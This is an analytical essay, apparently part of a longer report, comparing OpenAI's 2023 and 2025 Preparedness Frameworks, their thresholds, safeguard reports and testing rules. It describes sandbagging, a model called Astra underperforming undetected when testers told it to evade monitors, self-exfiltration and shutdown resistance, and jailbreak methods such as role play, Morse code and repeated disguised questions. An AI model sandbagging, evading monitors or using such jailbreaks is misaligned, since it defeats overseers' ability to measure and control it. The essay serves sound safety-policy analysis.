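| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests from how it performs in real use | Find a testing method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability |
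| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gaining resources, in ways that together cause severe harm | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Working against the protections placed on it, for example through deception or sabotage | Require safeguards that hold up against this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
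| Nuclear and radiological | Giving meaningful help towards a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Nuclear weapons clearly meet the severity criterion, but their risk is hard to measure. Much of the information needed to build a working bomb is classified, and OpenAI says it cannot fully study the risk without access to that information. It also points out that a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment. These requirements make it less plausible that a model's advice alone would be enough to cause a disaster.

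The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI says only that they are probably much less severe and that it will prioritize nuclear risks. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about both and tests whether they do. thezvi, who dislikes much of the revision, accepts this change because he considers biology by far the greatest of these threats.

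thezvi strongly opposes OpenAI's decision on autonomous replication. OpenAI says it does not yet understand well enough how this ability would lead to severe harm, which is a problem of plausibility and measurement. thezvi replies that models are gaining autonomy quickly and that a new set of tests, RepliBench, showed they were already close to being able to replicate. Under the 2023 framework, a model was Critical if it could survive and replicate profitably with minimal instruction.

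OpenAI's planned response adds to the problem. If a model showed this ability, OpenAI would make the subject a Tracked Category, but it would have to write the thresholds and decide what they required after the danger had appeared. thezvi suggests setting provisional thresholds now and relying on expert judgement until better tests are available.

Many other AI risks appear in neither group. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the framework with a broad catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT and finds that the framework calls for research or evaluation of only a small minority of them. This is partly intentional, since OpenAI limited the framework to severe harm.

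Sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards are a different case, because they could make OpenAI's other judgements unreliable. If a model deliberately does badly in a biology test, OpenAI may place it below High and never apply the safeguards it needs. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it was able to underperform in evaluations without detection. This doesn't show that Astra would try it unprompted, but it does mean that monitoring alone might not reveal whether a low score was genuine.

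## What changed when Low and Medium were removed and the thresholds reworded?

OpenAI kept the names High and Critical in 2025 but changed what a model has to do to reach them. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity became easier to reach, while several of the tests in biology and AI research became harder or disappeared. OpenAI also stopped using Low and Medium, so a model below High no longer gets a level.

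### Did Low and Medium do anything?

OpenAI explained the removal of Low and Medium in one sentence of its change log, saying that the two levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work", meaning that none of that work had depended on them.

That is fair for Low. Moving a model from Low to Medium gave it a new Scorecard entry, which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and leadership might have to approve, but OpenAI could still release the model and keep developing it.

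It is less accurate for Medium, which was the highest level a model could have after mitigation and still be deployed. OpenAI printed this rule beside the ratings in its system card for o1 (OpenAI, 2024) and again in the one for deep research, seven weeks before the revision.

OpenAI could reply that the rule had never stopped it from releasing a model, since it had not yet rated one High. It could also say that the rule didn't need the word "Medium". "Medium or below" means the same as "below High", so the definition of High determined which models OpenAI could release.

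When OpenAI removed the Medium level, it also deleted its description of how much danger it was willing to leave in a released model. Under that definition, a model could give experts meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It could also make skilled cyberattackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they spent on key tasks. Outsiders could see these limits, even if they might have thought them too generous. The 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it has no similar description of the risk that may remain.

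thezvi thinks the new requirement is mostly the same as bringing the risk down to Medium. He doubts that safeguards can do this unless the model was only slightly over the line to begin with.

### Using the lower levels as a warning

In 2023 OpenAI gave a different reason for using four levels, writing that "monitoring gradations of risk will enable us to get in front of escalating threats". It also expected the levels to help it match its mitigations to the severity of the risk.

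thezvi defends Low and Medium on similar grounds. He treated the levels as points on a numerical scale, with 1 for Low, 4 for Critical and 0 for no danger at all. When the first framework came out, thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, gave GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, these scores:

- 2.1 for cybersecurity;
- about 1.7 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
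- 1.5 for persuasion;
- 1.8 for autonomy;
- 2.2 for "unknown unknowns", which had their own row in OpenAI's sample Scorecard.

These were one outsider's guesses, but a shared scale let people dispute a particular number, compare one model with the next and ask how dangerous a Medium model was. thezvi accepts that OpenAI could release Medium models anyway, and that by 2025 any decent model would be at least Medium. He objects that a company needs to track a danger long before it becomes a problem.

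OpenAI's ratings give him some support, because in two categories a rise from Low to Medium gave anyone following the Scorecards a long warning before OpenAI treated a model as High. The rating for biological and related threats rose from Low for GPT-4o to Medium for o1-preview in September 2024, ten months before OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology. The cybersecurity rating rose from Low to Medium with deep research in February 2025, about a year before OpenAI treated a model as High in that category.

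The lower levels were also useful within a single test. For o1, OpenAI trained outside experts to use the four levels and had them rate conversations about nuclear and radiological weapons. According to OpenAI, they rated 32 of 42 conversations (76 per cent) Low and 10 Medium, after further reviewers had lowered four initial ratings of High. In the similar exercise for o3-mini, no more than about 56 per cent were rated Low. The experts may have asked harder questions the second time, so this doesn't prove that o3-mini was more dangerous. But if they had recorded only whether each conversation reached High, the final result would have been zero both times, and nobody would have had a reason to look into the difference.

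### The case for two levels

OpenAI said it had "streamlined" the levels to two thresholds "that map to specific operational commitments", so it has to act when a model crosses either one. This makes the rules easier to follow, and staff no longer have to decide whether a model is Low or Medium when the answer doesn't affect its release.

The old scale was also too coarse to give much warning once a model had reached Medium. o1-preview and deep research had the same biological rating, but only deep research came with a warning from OpenAI that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices. OpenAI gave that warning in words because the Scorecard had no way to express it. Deep research was already rated Medium in all four categories, so the next increase the Scorecard could show was a rating of High.

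thezvi had seen this problem in 2023. He was mostly comfortable with releasing a model that had just reached Medium, but not with releasing every model that had failed to reach High. On his scale, Medium covered everything from 2.0 to 2.9. He wanted OpenAI to publish continuous numbers, which would have shown the difference.

OpenAI also had less need for detail below High while it relied on its models being too weak to cause a catastrophe, because its safety case only had to show that a model was below High. That changed in July 2025 with the release of *ChatGPT agent*, the first system for which OpenAI's safeguards were "load-bearing", according to the online commentary *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*.

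OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* places both models below High without assigning them a lower level. The card still includes test results, and comparing a score with a cutoff OpenAI chose in advance can be more informative than the label "Medium". Astra's result on the bat coronavirus test, for example, showed how far the model was from the score that would suggest Critical capability. However, each test has its own scale. Readers can compare models on one test if OpenAI keeps using it, but they can't easily tell whether models are getting close to High in a category as a whole.

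OpenAI could have kept the warning and still tied every level to an action. The 2025 framework already includes a suitable one, OpenAI's promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. OpenAI could have named that point and announced when a model reached it.

### Which thresholds moved?

The wording of High and Critical matters more than the loss of the lower levels, because it determines when OpenAI must act. For some changes, the wording alone shows whether a threshold became easier or harder to reach. If every model that meets the old threshold would also meet the new one, models reach the new one earlier or at the same time. If OpenAI deletes one of several tests joined by "or", models have fewer ways to reach the threshold, so they reach it later or at the same time. Other changes can't be compared from the wording, because a model could meet either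 version of the threshold without meeting the other.

| Threshold | Test in 2023 | Test in 2025 | When the trigger now comes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, High | Help an expert develop a new threat | Deleted | Later |
| Biology, High | Help people with basic training create a threat | Much the same, but compared with the tools of 2021 | Earlier, as other AI tools improve |
| Biology, Critical | Help anyone create a known threat | Deleted | Later |
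| Biology, Critical | Make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat without human help | The same, for biological threats only | Later for the other three |
| Cybersecurity, High | Develop valuable exploits against hardened targets alone, or carry out such an attack from a detailed plan | Remove the bottlenecks that limit attacks | Probably earlier |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Create zero-day exploits across all software projects | Create them for many hardened critical systems | Earlier |
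| Autonomy, High | Do open-ended research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Help researchers as much as a good mid-career assistant would | Cannot be ranked |
| Autonomy, Critical | Survive and copy itself in the wild, or escape OpenAI's security | Deleted | Later, or never |
| Autonomy, Critical | Do AI research alone, for example by finding a twofold gain in efficiency | Be a superhuman researcher, or speed up progress fivefold for several months | Almost certainly later |

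OpenAI left two Critical thresholds essentially unchanged. A model meets the first if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, and the second if it can invent and carry out a new kind of cyberattack when given only a goal.

### Biology: fewer tests, but a fixed comparison

Under the 2023 wording, a model was rated High if it helped an expert develop any new threat, even a weak one. OpenAI called this a "leading indicator" of catastrophic new threats, for which vaccines and other defences would be much weaker or wouldn't exist. Under the 2025 wording, a model that helps experts make something new but mild reaches neither threshold, because High requires helping novices create a known threat and Critical requires a more dangerous new one.

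How much this matters depends on how much more capable a model must be to help with a very dangerous new threat than with a weak one. thezvi thought the difference was small. He guessed that a model able to help with the weak threat during testing could help a determined expert with the dangerous one. If he is right, few models will fall into the gap, because a model that can help with the weak threat will already be Critical. If not, OpenAI has given up a warning that could have come well before Critical.

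The other deleted test made a model Critical if it let anyone, even someone with no scientific training, create a known threat. Such a model is now High, so OpenAI can keep developing it with the protections for High instead of having to halt. thezvi had also questioned the distinction between helping a first-year student and helping anyone. He thought a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory science course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook, so a model that could help a first-year student could soon help almost anyone. He concluded that both tests belonged at the same level. OpenAI's revision puts both at the same level, but at High rather than Critical.

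OpenAI also narrowed the Critical test for a model that makes a weapon without human help. The 2023 test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the test now covers only biological ones. A model that could run a laboratory and produce a nerve agent by itself would therefore not be Critical under this test, although it would presumably be High because a novice could use it.

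The new baseline has the opposite effect. In 2023 OpenAI looked for "meaningfully improved" help and compared it only with "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines. Those resources would come to include better chatbots, so the threshold could rise over time. The 2025 revision prevents this by using a fixed 2021 baseline. The difference between the two baselines was small in 2023 but grows every year.

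thezvi said in 2025 that OpenAI had strengthened the biological thresholds and that the definitions made more sense. The definitions are certainly tidier, with known threats at High and mostly new ones at Critical. But only the fixed comparison makes a threshold stricter, and the deletions and the narrower Critical test all make one looser. The fixed comparison may still have mattered most at first, because OpenAI's warnings in early 2025 were about novices, and it kept that test.

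### Cybersecurity: a Critical threshold that a model can reach

The 2023 Critical threshold required a model to create working zero-day exploits "across all software projects". Taken literally, one program that the model couldn't break would keep it below the threshold, and OpenAI could never have tested every program. The 2025 wording requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The new threshold is easier to reach, because any model that could break all software could also break many critical systems.

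thezvi had asked for a change like this in 2023. He suggested replacing "all" with "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of", because a model that met the original definition might be able to take control of much of civilisation's computing. He did not want OpenAI even to train such a system. OpenAI's new wording goes a good way towards meeting that objection, though it never says how many systems count as "many".

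OpenAI did not change the test for planning and carrying out a new kind of attack, so the easier test will make no difference if a model first reaches Critical that way.

Models probably reach High earlier as well. In 2023 OpenAI was thinking of scarce, valuable exploits, such as one that takes over an iPhone without its owner tapping anything. It deliberately left out the ability to find weaker flaws that attackers could already buy cheaply. The 2025 wording covers any "operationally relevant" flaw, and attacks on targets that are only "reasonably hardened".

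The new wording may also cover a model that needs human help. thezvi had imagined a GPT-5 that let many moderately skilled users carry out valuable exploits, but only with repeated human help, and he thought it was not obvious that OpenAI could responsibly release it. Under the 2023 framework, such a model would have fallen below High, because High required a model to work without human intervention. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that a High model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks, which leaves room for other ways of removing them.

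The new High threshold is probably earlier than the old one, but one change in wording makes this uncertain. In 2023, a model could reach High with a proof of concept, a demonstration that an exploit works. The 2025 wording mentions automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws, so a model that stopped at the demonstration might no longer qualify.

thezvi considered the cybersecurity thresholds "reworded but essentially unchanged". That is reasonable for High, where much depends on how OpenAI reads its own terms. It understates the change to Critical, where the old test was close to impossible to pass.

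### Autonomy: from what a model can do to how fast research goes

OpenAI changed the autonomy threshold most. In 2023 it rated a model High in autonomy if the model could do new, open-ended machine-learning work in a real company codebase, and that work would be a significant step towards self-improvement. Its example was a change to OpenAI's own code that trained a new model on varied data to make that model better at editing code. The 2025 test instead measures the model's overall effect on OpenAI's researchers.

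A model could pass either test without passing the other. It might complete one impressive project but fail so often that researchers gained little from it. Or it might save them a lot of time on small, clearly defined jobs but never complete an open-ended one.

Later results suggest that a model would meet the old threshold before the new one. OpenAI placed Astra below High, although the model tracked down most of the difficult research bugs in its test. Such a model might well manage something like the 2023 example. But this evidence is weak, because finding a bug is not open-ended research.

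OpenAI deleted two tests from the Critical threshold. One was for survival in the wild, which OpenAI now leaves to a Research Category. The other was for escape, and it had made a model Critical if it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", meaning copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the company's defences.

thezvi believes the cybersecurity thresholds still cover escape. They do in part, since OpenAI lists attacks on its own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical model. But a model that got out through one careless setting would not have shown that it could break into many hardened systems, or invent a new kind of attack.

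The old escape test depended on OpenAI's security as well as the model, which may help to explain why OpenAI dropped it. A fairly weak model could be Critical if the security was poor, and OpenAI could have brought the same model below Critical on this test by improving its defences. That is awkward in a measure of capability, but it gave the company a good reason to improve them.

The remaining Critical test in 2023 was whether a model could do AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI's example was a model that finds and confirms, on its own, a way to get the same result with half the computing power. In 2025 OpenAI replaced this test with either a "superhuman" research agent or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

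A model that worked autonomously as well as an ordinary researcher could meet the old test but neither of the new ones, because it would not be superhuman. thezvi places all three of the old autonomy tests well below the level of a superhuman researcher, and thinks a model that met any of them would already be an emergency.

The speed test is harder in a different way. A model might make one discovery that yields a twofold gain and never make another, but to keep research moving five times as fast, models would have to help produce improvements repeatedly. The new test is not strictly harder than the old one, because a model could in theory pass it by making human researchers much faster, without being able to work alone. But a model with that much influence on research would very probably have already found at least one large efficiency gain by itself.

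In 2023, OpenAI feared an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which each improvement makes the next one easier. A reasonable argument for the change is that months of much faster progress are far better evidence of such a cycle than a single gain, which might come from luck or an easy problem. But a threshold that stops development is most useful before the cycle starts, and the old example was better for that purpose. OpenAI could have used a few autonomous discoveries as the trigger and kept the speed test as confirmation.

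### One model under both frameworks

Suppose OpenAI has a model with the following abilities before it adds any safeguards:

- It can help an expert develop a new but fairly mild pathogen. It is of little use to novices.
- It can break into many well-defended banks and power grids with zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help. Some other software defeats it, and it can't plan a new kind of attack from a general goal.
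- It once found and confirmed, entirely by itself, a way to halve the computing power needed for training. It fails at most other research tasks, so OpenAI's researchers get less from it than they would from a good assistant.
- It writes political arguments about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece.

| Category | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | High | Below High |
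| Cybersecurity | High | Critical |
| Autonomy or self-improvement | Critical | Below High |
| Persuasion | Medium | No rating |

The model reaches Critical under both frameworks, but for different reasons. The 2023 framework would have rated it Critical for its research discovery and only High for its hacking. The 2025 framework rates it Critical for its hacking, and the discovery no longer qualifies even as High.

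Suppose the same model were bad at hacking. Under the 2023 framework, it would still be Critical, and OpenAI would need mitigations that lowered it to High before developing it further and to Medium before releasing it. Under the 2025 framework, it would be below High in every Tracked Category, so neither the High nor the Critical threshold would prevent OpenAI from releasing it.

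## Why are there now two reports in place of one scorecard?

OpenAI replaced the Scorecard because it had been using the same kind of test to measure a model's abilities and its safeguards. These tests could show what the model was able to do, but they were a poor way to find out whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. OpenAI now describes the abilities in a Capabilities Report and the safeguards in a Safeguards Report. It publishes only some of their contents, and it has never said how effective the safeguards must be.

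### How refusals hid the danger

To fill in the Scorecard, OpenAI ran the same tests before and after adding safety measures. A model with good safety training refused the dangerous questions. Because a refusal scored no better than a wrong answer, the second score fell, and the risk rating could fall with it. OpenAI called this a "flawed approach" in the change log of the 2025 framework.

For example, suppose a test has 100 questions about making a biological weapon, and a model without safeguards answers 80 correctly. OpenAI then trains the model to refuse such questions. The model now refuses all 100, so its score drops from 80 per cent to 0.

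A real attacker would try again after a refusal, and could disguise the question, perhaps as part of a story. This is called a jailbreak. Suppose each new disguise has a 5 per cent chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that 60 disguises all fail is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. An attacker who tried up to 60 disguises for each question would therefore get about 76 correct answers, almost as many as from the model without safeguards, while the official score would still be 0.

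The same score could also fail to reflect a safeguard that works. Suppose OpenAI closes an account after ten suspicious requests. The attacker then has only a 40 per cent chance of getting past a single refusal before losing the account. The risk is much lower, but the test score stays the same because OpenAI has not changed the model.

The 2023 framework did allow for some of this, since OpenAI promised to look for the "worst known case" after mitigation as well as before, which could have included jailbreaks. But the framework's sample Scorecard treated lower scores as lower risk. In one example, a model could do some freelance jobs before mitigation and none afterwards, which helped lower its autonomy rating from Medium to Low.

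Deep research shows how misleading the second score could be. OpenAI tested it with long questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. A research version without the final safety training scored above 20 per cent on every stage, while the released version scored 0 because it refused to answer.

Safety training made much less difference on other biology tests. The released version scored 55 per cent on the virology questions, compared with 62 per cent for the research version. The released version also got the highest score of any model on correcting laboratory protocols. The model probably answered these questions because they look like ordinary laboratory problems. The score after mitigation therefore depended partly on how alarming a question sounded.

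Outside testers got around some of deep research's refusals with role play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. Because they concentrated on subjects such as privacy and dangerous advice, their results don't establish whether these methods would also have got past the biology refusals, and neither does the score of 0.

Despite that score, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) still rated deep research Medium for biology after mitigation. It had also declined to lower o3-mini's ratings a few weeks earlier. OpenAI had largely stopped relying on the method by the time it abandoned it.

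### From one table to two reports

In its announcement, OpenAI described Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as" the Scorecard. In fact they replace only the column for risk before mitigation, and the Safeguards Report replaces the other. For a model that reaches a threshold, the process works like this:

1. **Test the model without its refusals.** The Capabilities Report contains the automated test results and anything that affects how to interpret them.
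2. **Decide whether the model has reached a threshold.** The SAG reviews the report and can ask for more evidence.
3. **List the routes to harm.** OpenAI works out the plausible ways in which this particular release could lead to severe harm.
4. **Choose safeguards for each route.** For each safeguard, OpenAI also chooses a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach, called an efficacy threshold.
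5. **Write the Safeguards Report.** OpenAI matches each route to its safeguards and security controls, gives evidence that they work, assesses the risk that remains and states any notable limitations of the information.
6. **Decide on the release.** The SAG judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

Having two reports separates a model's capability from its risk. OpenAI wrote in the change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". For example, the company could let a trusted vaccine laboratory use everything a model knows about biology, while refusing the same requests from everyone else.

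OpenAI doesn't have to repeat the whole process for every model. If an existing Safeguards Report covers the risks, a new release may not need its own, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. It must reassess if the conditions of a release change so much that the old reports no longer apply, for instance if it publishes the model's weights or lets customers train it further.

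OpenAI soon had a reason to reuse its earlier work. According to its *GPT-5* system card, the company treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High capability in biology, as it had ChatGPT agent, and activated the safeguards for that level. Reuse saves time, but old evidence can become misleading as models improve. A jailbreak that got only vague advice from an older model might get a working protocol from a more capable one, even if it succeeds no more often.

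### What OpenAI can claim about its safeguards

OpenAI considers two main sources of harm, malicious users and a misaligned model. It lists claims it could make about each, with examples of supporting evidence. Some of that evidence comes from red-teamers, who play the part of attackers.

| Source of harm | Claim | Evidence OpenAI might use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious users | Robustness: they can't get the dangerous help | How much effort red-teamers need to break the refusals; results of public competitions to find jailbreaks |
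| Malicious users | Usage monitoring: OpenAI will stop them in time | How many harmful requests the monitors catch; how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak |
| Malicious users | Trust-based access: only people who won't cause severe harm can use the model | A gradual release to more users, with checks for abuse |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability: it can't carry out the harm alone | Tests of long tasks without human direction |
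| Misaligned model | Value alignment: it avoids harm even without instructions | Attempts to provoke harmful behaviour; the record of earlier models |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment: it follows instructions that rule out the harm | Large-scale use or testing in realistic settings |
| Misaligned model | System oversight: people and other AI systems will stop it | Red-teamers imitate or train a hostile model to see whether monitors catch it |
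| Misaligned model | System architecture: it lacks the access it would need | Tests of whether it can get past deliberately weakened controls |

A single claim can be enough to cover a route to harm, so OpenAI could rely entirely on restricting access for one route and on monitoring for another.

The best evidence in the table measures how hard the safeguards are to defeat. For example, OpenAI might find that red-teamers need 60 attempts to get one answer, which the old score of 0 could not show. The history of jailbreaks found by monitoring is weaker evidence because it leaves out any attack that nobody noticed. This omission is serious because one skilled group might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

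Evidence about a model's values is harder to trust. A model that behaves well in tests might behave differently later, particularly if it can recognise a test, and an earlier model's good record is weak evidence about a more capable one. Tests of oversight partly avoid this problem because red-teamers don't have to wait for the real model to reveal bad intentions. They can train a hostile model and see whether the monitors catch it. OpenAI acknowledges that many of the techniques it lists need further research.

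### The SAG's three possible findings

When the SAG reviews the safeguards, it considers the model's capabilities, the harm they could cause, how well the protections work and the existing risk from other companies' models. It can then do one of three things:

- say it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend release;
- ask for further tests of the safeguards;
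- find that the safeguards are not good enough, and recommend stronger ones or different conditions for the release.

Even the third finding doesn't have to stop a release. The SAG might recommend offering the model only to trusted customers, for example. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The framework explicitly lets leadership accept any remaining risk. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* objects that this allows the chief executive to deploy even more dangerous systems, especially if other companies do so. OpenAI promises to check any reasonable evidence it later finds that a safeguard isn't working, and to review whether its protections are still sufficient.

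### What outsiders can see

OpenAI does not promise to publish either report. For "major deployments", it promises to publish the scope of its tests, the capability results for each Tracked Category, its reasons for the release and any other decisive facts about the model. If a model is above the High threshold, OpenAI will add information about the safeguards. It can shorten or redact any of this where necessary, for example to protect safety or its intellectual property.

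OpenAI keeps an internal record of the reports, the SAG's decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendations, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The list of public disclosures does not include the SAG's recommendation, the assessment of remaining risk or the limitations stated in the Safeguards Report. It is not clear that OpenAI would have to tell the public if leadership rejected the SAG's advice.

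The July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, for example, shows outsiders a lot of the evidence about its capabilities. OpenAI had seven biosecurity experts each spend three to five hours using a version that did not refuse requests. On average, they rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but they thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills. Some of its mistakes could have set back a person with moderate experience by months.

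The card also includes mixed results. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, chose ten difficult questions that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It did worse than o3 in two other tests, but the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after only a few seconds of reasoning. OpenAI also corrected its April finding that one version of o3 beat the median scientist at fixing laboratory protocols, by 43 per cent to 42. o3 fell below the median after OpenAI did more to remove answers the model could have found online.

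OpenAI also described its biological safeguards and their test results in the card. But outsiders can't compare this account with the internal Safeguards Report, so they can't tell which routes to harm, test results or doubts OpenAI left out.

The same card shows how incomplete published evidence about safeguards can be, though the example is from outside the Tracked Categories. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or other material to take control of a model that reads it. OpenAI lists six protections against this, but its main results cover only the model's own behaviour. In the hardest test, the model resisted 67 per cent of attempts to make it fetch and leak private information. The results don't show how many of the other attempts the remaining protections would have stopped. OpenAI also withheld details of outside testers' attacks to avoid giving future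 attackers "a roadmap".

*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised the card for giving "valuable transparency into both capabilities and limitations". The card gives more information than the Scorecard on the deep research web page, which had a one-word rating for each category. But the full deep research system card already contained many pages of test results, so OpenAI was publishing detailed evidence before it introduced the two reports.

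Outside testers sometimes publish more. In 2026 SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* summarised its tests of another OpenAI model and made the full assessment public. SecureBio tested a release candidate and a "railfree" version, which lacked the usual safety restrictions. The railfree version found a way past certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. Anyone can read this independent evidence without access to OpenAI's own reports, but it is mainly about what the model can do.

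### How good do the safeguards have to be?

The main weakness of the new system is that OpenAI sets no required level of assurance. In its announcement, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" the risks. The new process is more thorough, but OpenAI never said how small the remaining risk or how strong the evidence must be. In the invented example, each disguised question had a 5 per cent chance of success. The framework doesn't show whether 5 per cent, or even 1 per cent, would be acceptable.

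Other companies have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the greatest risk they will accept, as both a probability and a severity of harm. They also want each measurable sign of danger to have a matching, measurable standard of protection. For example, if a model beats most virologists in a test, the company might require that a skilled team be unable to get a dangerous protocol from the released version in 500 hours. If the company could not meet that standard, it would pause. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives the severity, but the company has not given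 a probability.

OpenAI has no fixed standard for safeguards, so the decision depends on whether the SAG feels confident and leadership agrees. It does offer several partial substitutes. It chooses an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it doesn't promise to publish these thresholds. It expressly requires staff to set the scores in its automated capability tests before testing begins, but it doesn't expressly require this for the safeguard thresholds. It may also ask outsiders to test the safeguards or give the SAG an independent opinion, but it decides when.

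A reasonable argument against setting a single acceptable probability is that nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and that safeguards can weaken quickly. A jailbreak that takes 60 attempts today might take one tomorrow if somebody posts it online. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be practical while the science is so uncertain, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

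That argument doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't publish its efficacy thresholds. Before each release, it could announce how long the safeguards must withstand attacks by a skilled team, and afterwards report how long they did. This would give attackers little help, because they would learn how hard the safeguards are to break but not how to break them.

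## Can automated tests show whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Automated tests can show that a model has a skill related to a threshold, and they are quick enough to run for every release. They can't show that the skill would lead to real harm, and a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. OpenAI therefore checks some results with slower investigations, but the 2025 framework doesn't require one for every model.

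### From a test score to a decision

Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of a proxy that is easier to measure than the danger itself. For example, OpenAI can't let a model help someone make a pathogen as a test, so it asks the model why a laboratory procedure failed.

Each scalable evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance. A model that reaches this score may have crossed the High or Critical capability threshold, but the score alone doesn't establish that it has.

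A "deep dive" is a slower inquiry that checks what the automated tests indicate. OpenAI might have experts probe the model, ask an outside organisation to test it, or run a study in a laboratory. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can also request any other work.

After reading the test results, the SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the SAG may conclude that the model is below the High threshold and recommend no further action. A model with low scores on the automated tests can therefore be released without a deep dive. OpenAI also says it needs "periodic" deep dives to check that the tests still work, but it gives no schedule.

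### Getting the model to do its best

OpenAI wants its tests to show everything an attacker could get out of a model. The 2025 framework has three main rules for this:

- use the model's most capable settings;
- use a version that almost never refuses, even if OpenAI has to make one specially;
- use the best available scaffolds, meaning the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a long task.

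Even with these rules, OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because somebody may later find a better prompt or scaffold. It promises to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests when necessary.

A lower bound on a model's ability can show that the model has reached a threshold, but it can't rule that out. If a model scores 50 on a test with an indicative threshold of 60, its real ability could still be 65. The SAG can still reasonably place the model below High if OpenAI set the threshold low enough to allow for untried techniques that could raise the score. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account, but it doesn't publish the margin it allows.

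### What OpenAI dropped from the 2023 rules

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI also had to test versions that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for the particular misuse. Extra training in a subject such as virology may add to a model's knowledge, whereas removing its refusals only makes its existing knowledge available.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but it no longer generally requires specialised training for these tests. Instead, OpenAI matches its tests to the access it expects attackers to have. For example, it would fine-tune a model for testing if it planned to release the weights.

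Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to this change. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated. He accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were needed. The word "quietly" is fair, because OpenAI says in its change log that it now gives more detail about elicitation but doesn't mention dropping this requirement.

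OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Adler publicly. A few days earlier, when the Financial Times reported a similar complaint, OpenAI said there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning and that it was confident in its methods. The lack of an agreed recipe might explain why companies test differently, but not why OpenAI dropped a requirement it had set for itself.

A better argument for the change is that most attackers can reach the model only through OpenAI's servers and can't retrain it unless OpenAI lets them. A test of a retrained model would measure a danger those attackers couldn't cause. But someone who stole the weights could retrain the model. OpenAI requires its strongest security practices only for models that reach High, so the new rules could leave a model less well protected against theft if specialised training would take it from just below High to above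 it.

OpenAI tested fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights. METR (2025) reviewed the method to help OpenAI determine whether an attacker could train the model past the framework's thresholds. It sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group. The review was deliberately narrow, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

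OpenAI also dropped its 2023 promise to retest whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute includes gains from better training methods as well as extra computing power, so making training twice as efficient doubles it. OpenAI would have had to test a model about four times as its effective compute grew sixteenfold.

Now OpenAI chooses "an appropriate checkpoint" if it forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk before release. This lets OpenAI test at the most useful moment, but outsiders can't check the forecast if they haven't seen it. OpenAI could have kept the old rule and still tested more often, because the rule was only a minimum and OpenAI had promised to test as often as necessary to catch any significant change.

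Small updates raise a similar problem. The framework covers them if they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability, but OpenAI has to do some testing to discover an unexpected gain.

### What the tests look like

TroubleshootingBench is one of four tests that OpenAI used to judge whether Astra had reached the High threshold in biology. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. They wrote three questions about each procedure, introducing a realistic mistake and describing how the experiment failed. The model has to find the mistake and correct it. The procedures are not online, so the model can't look up the answers.

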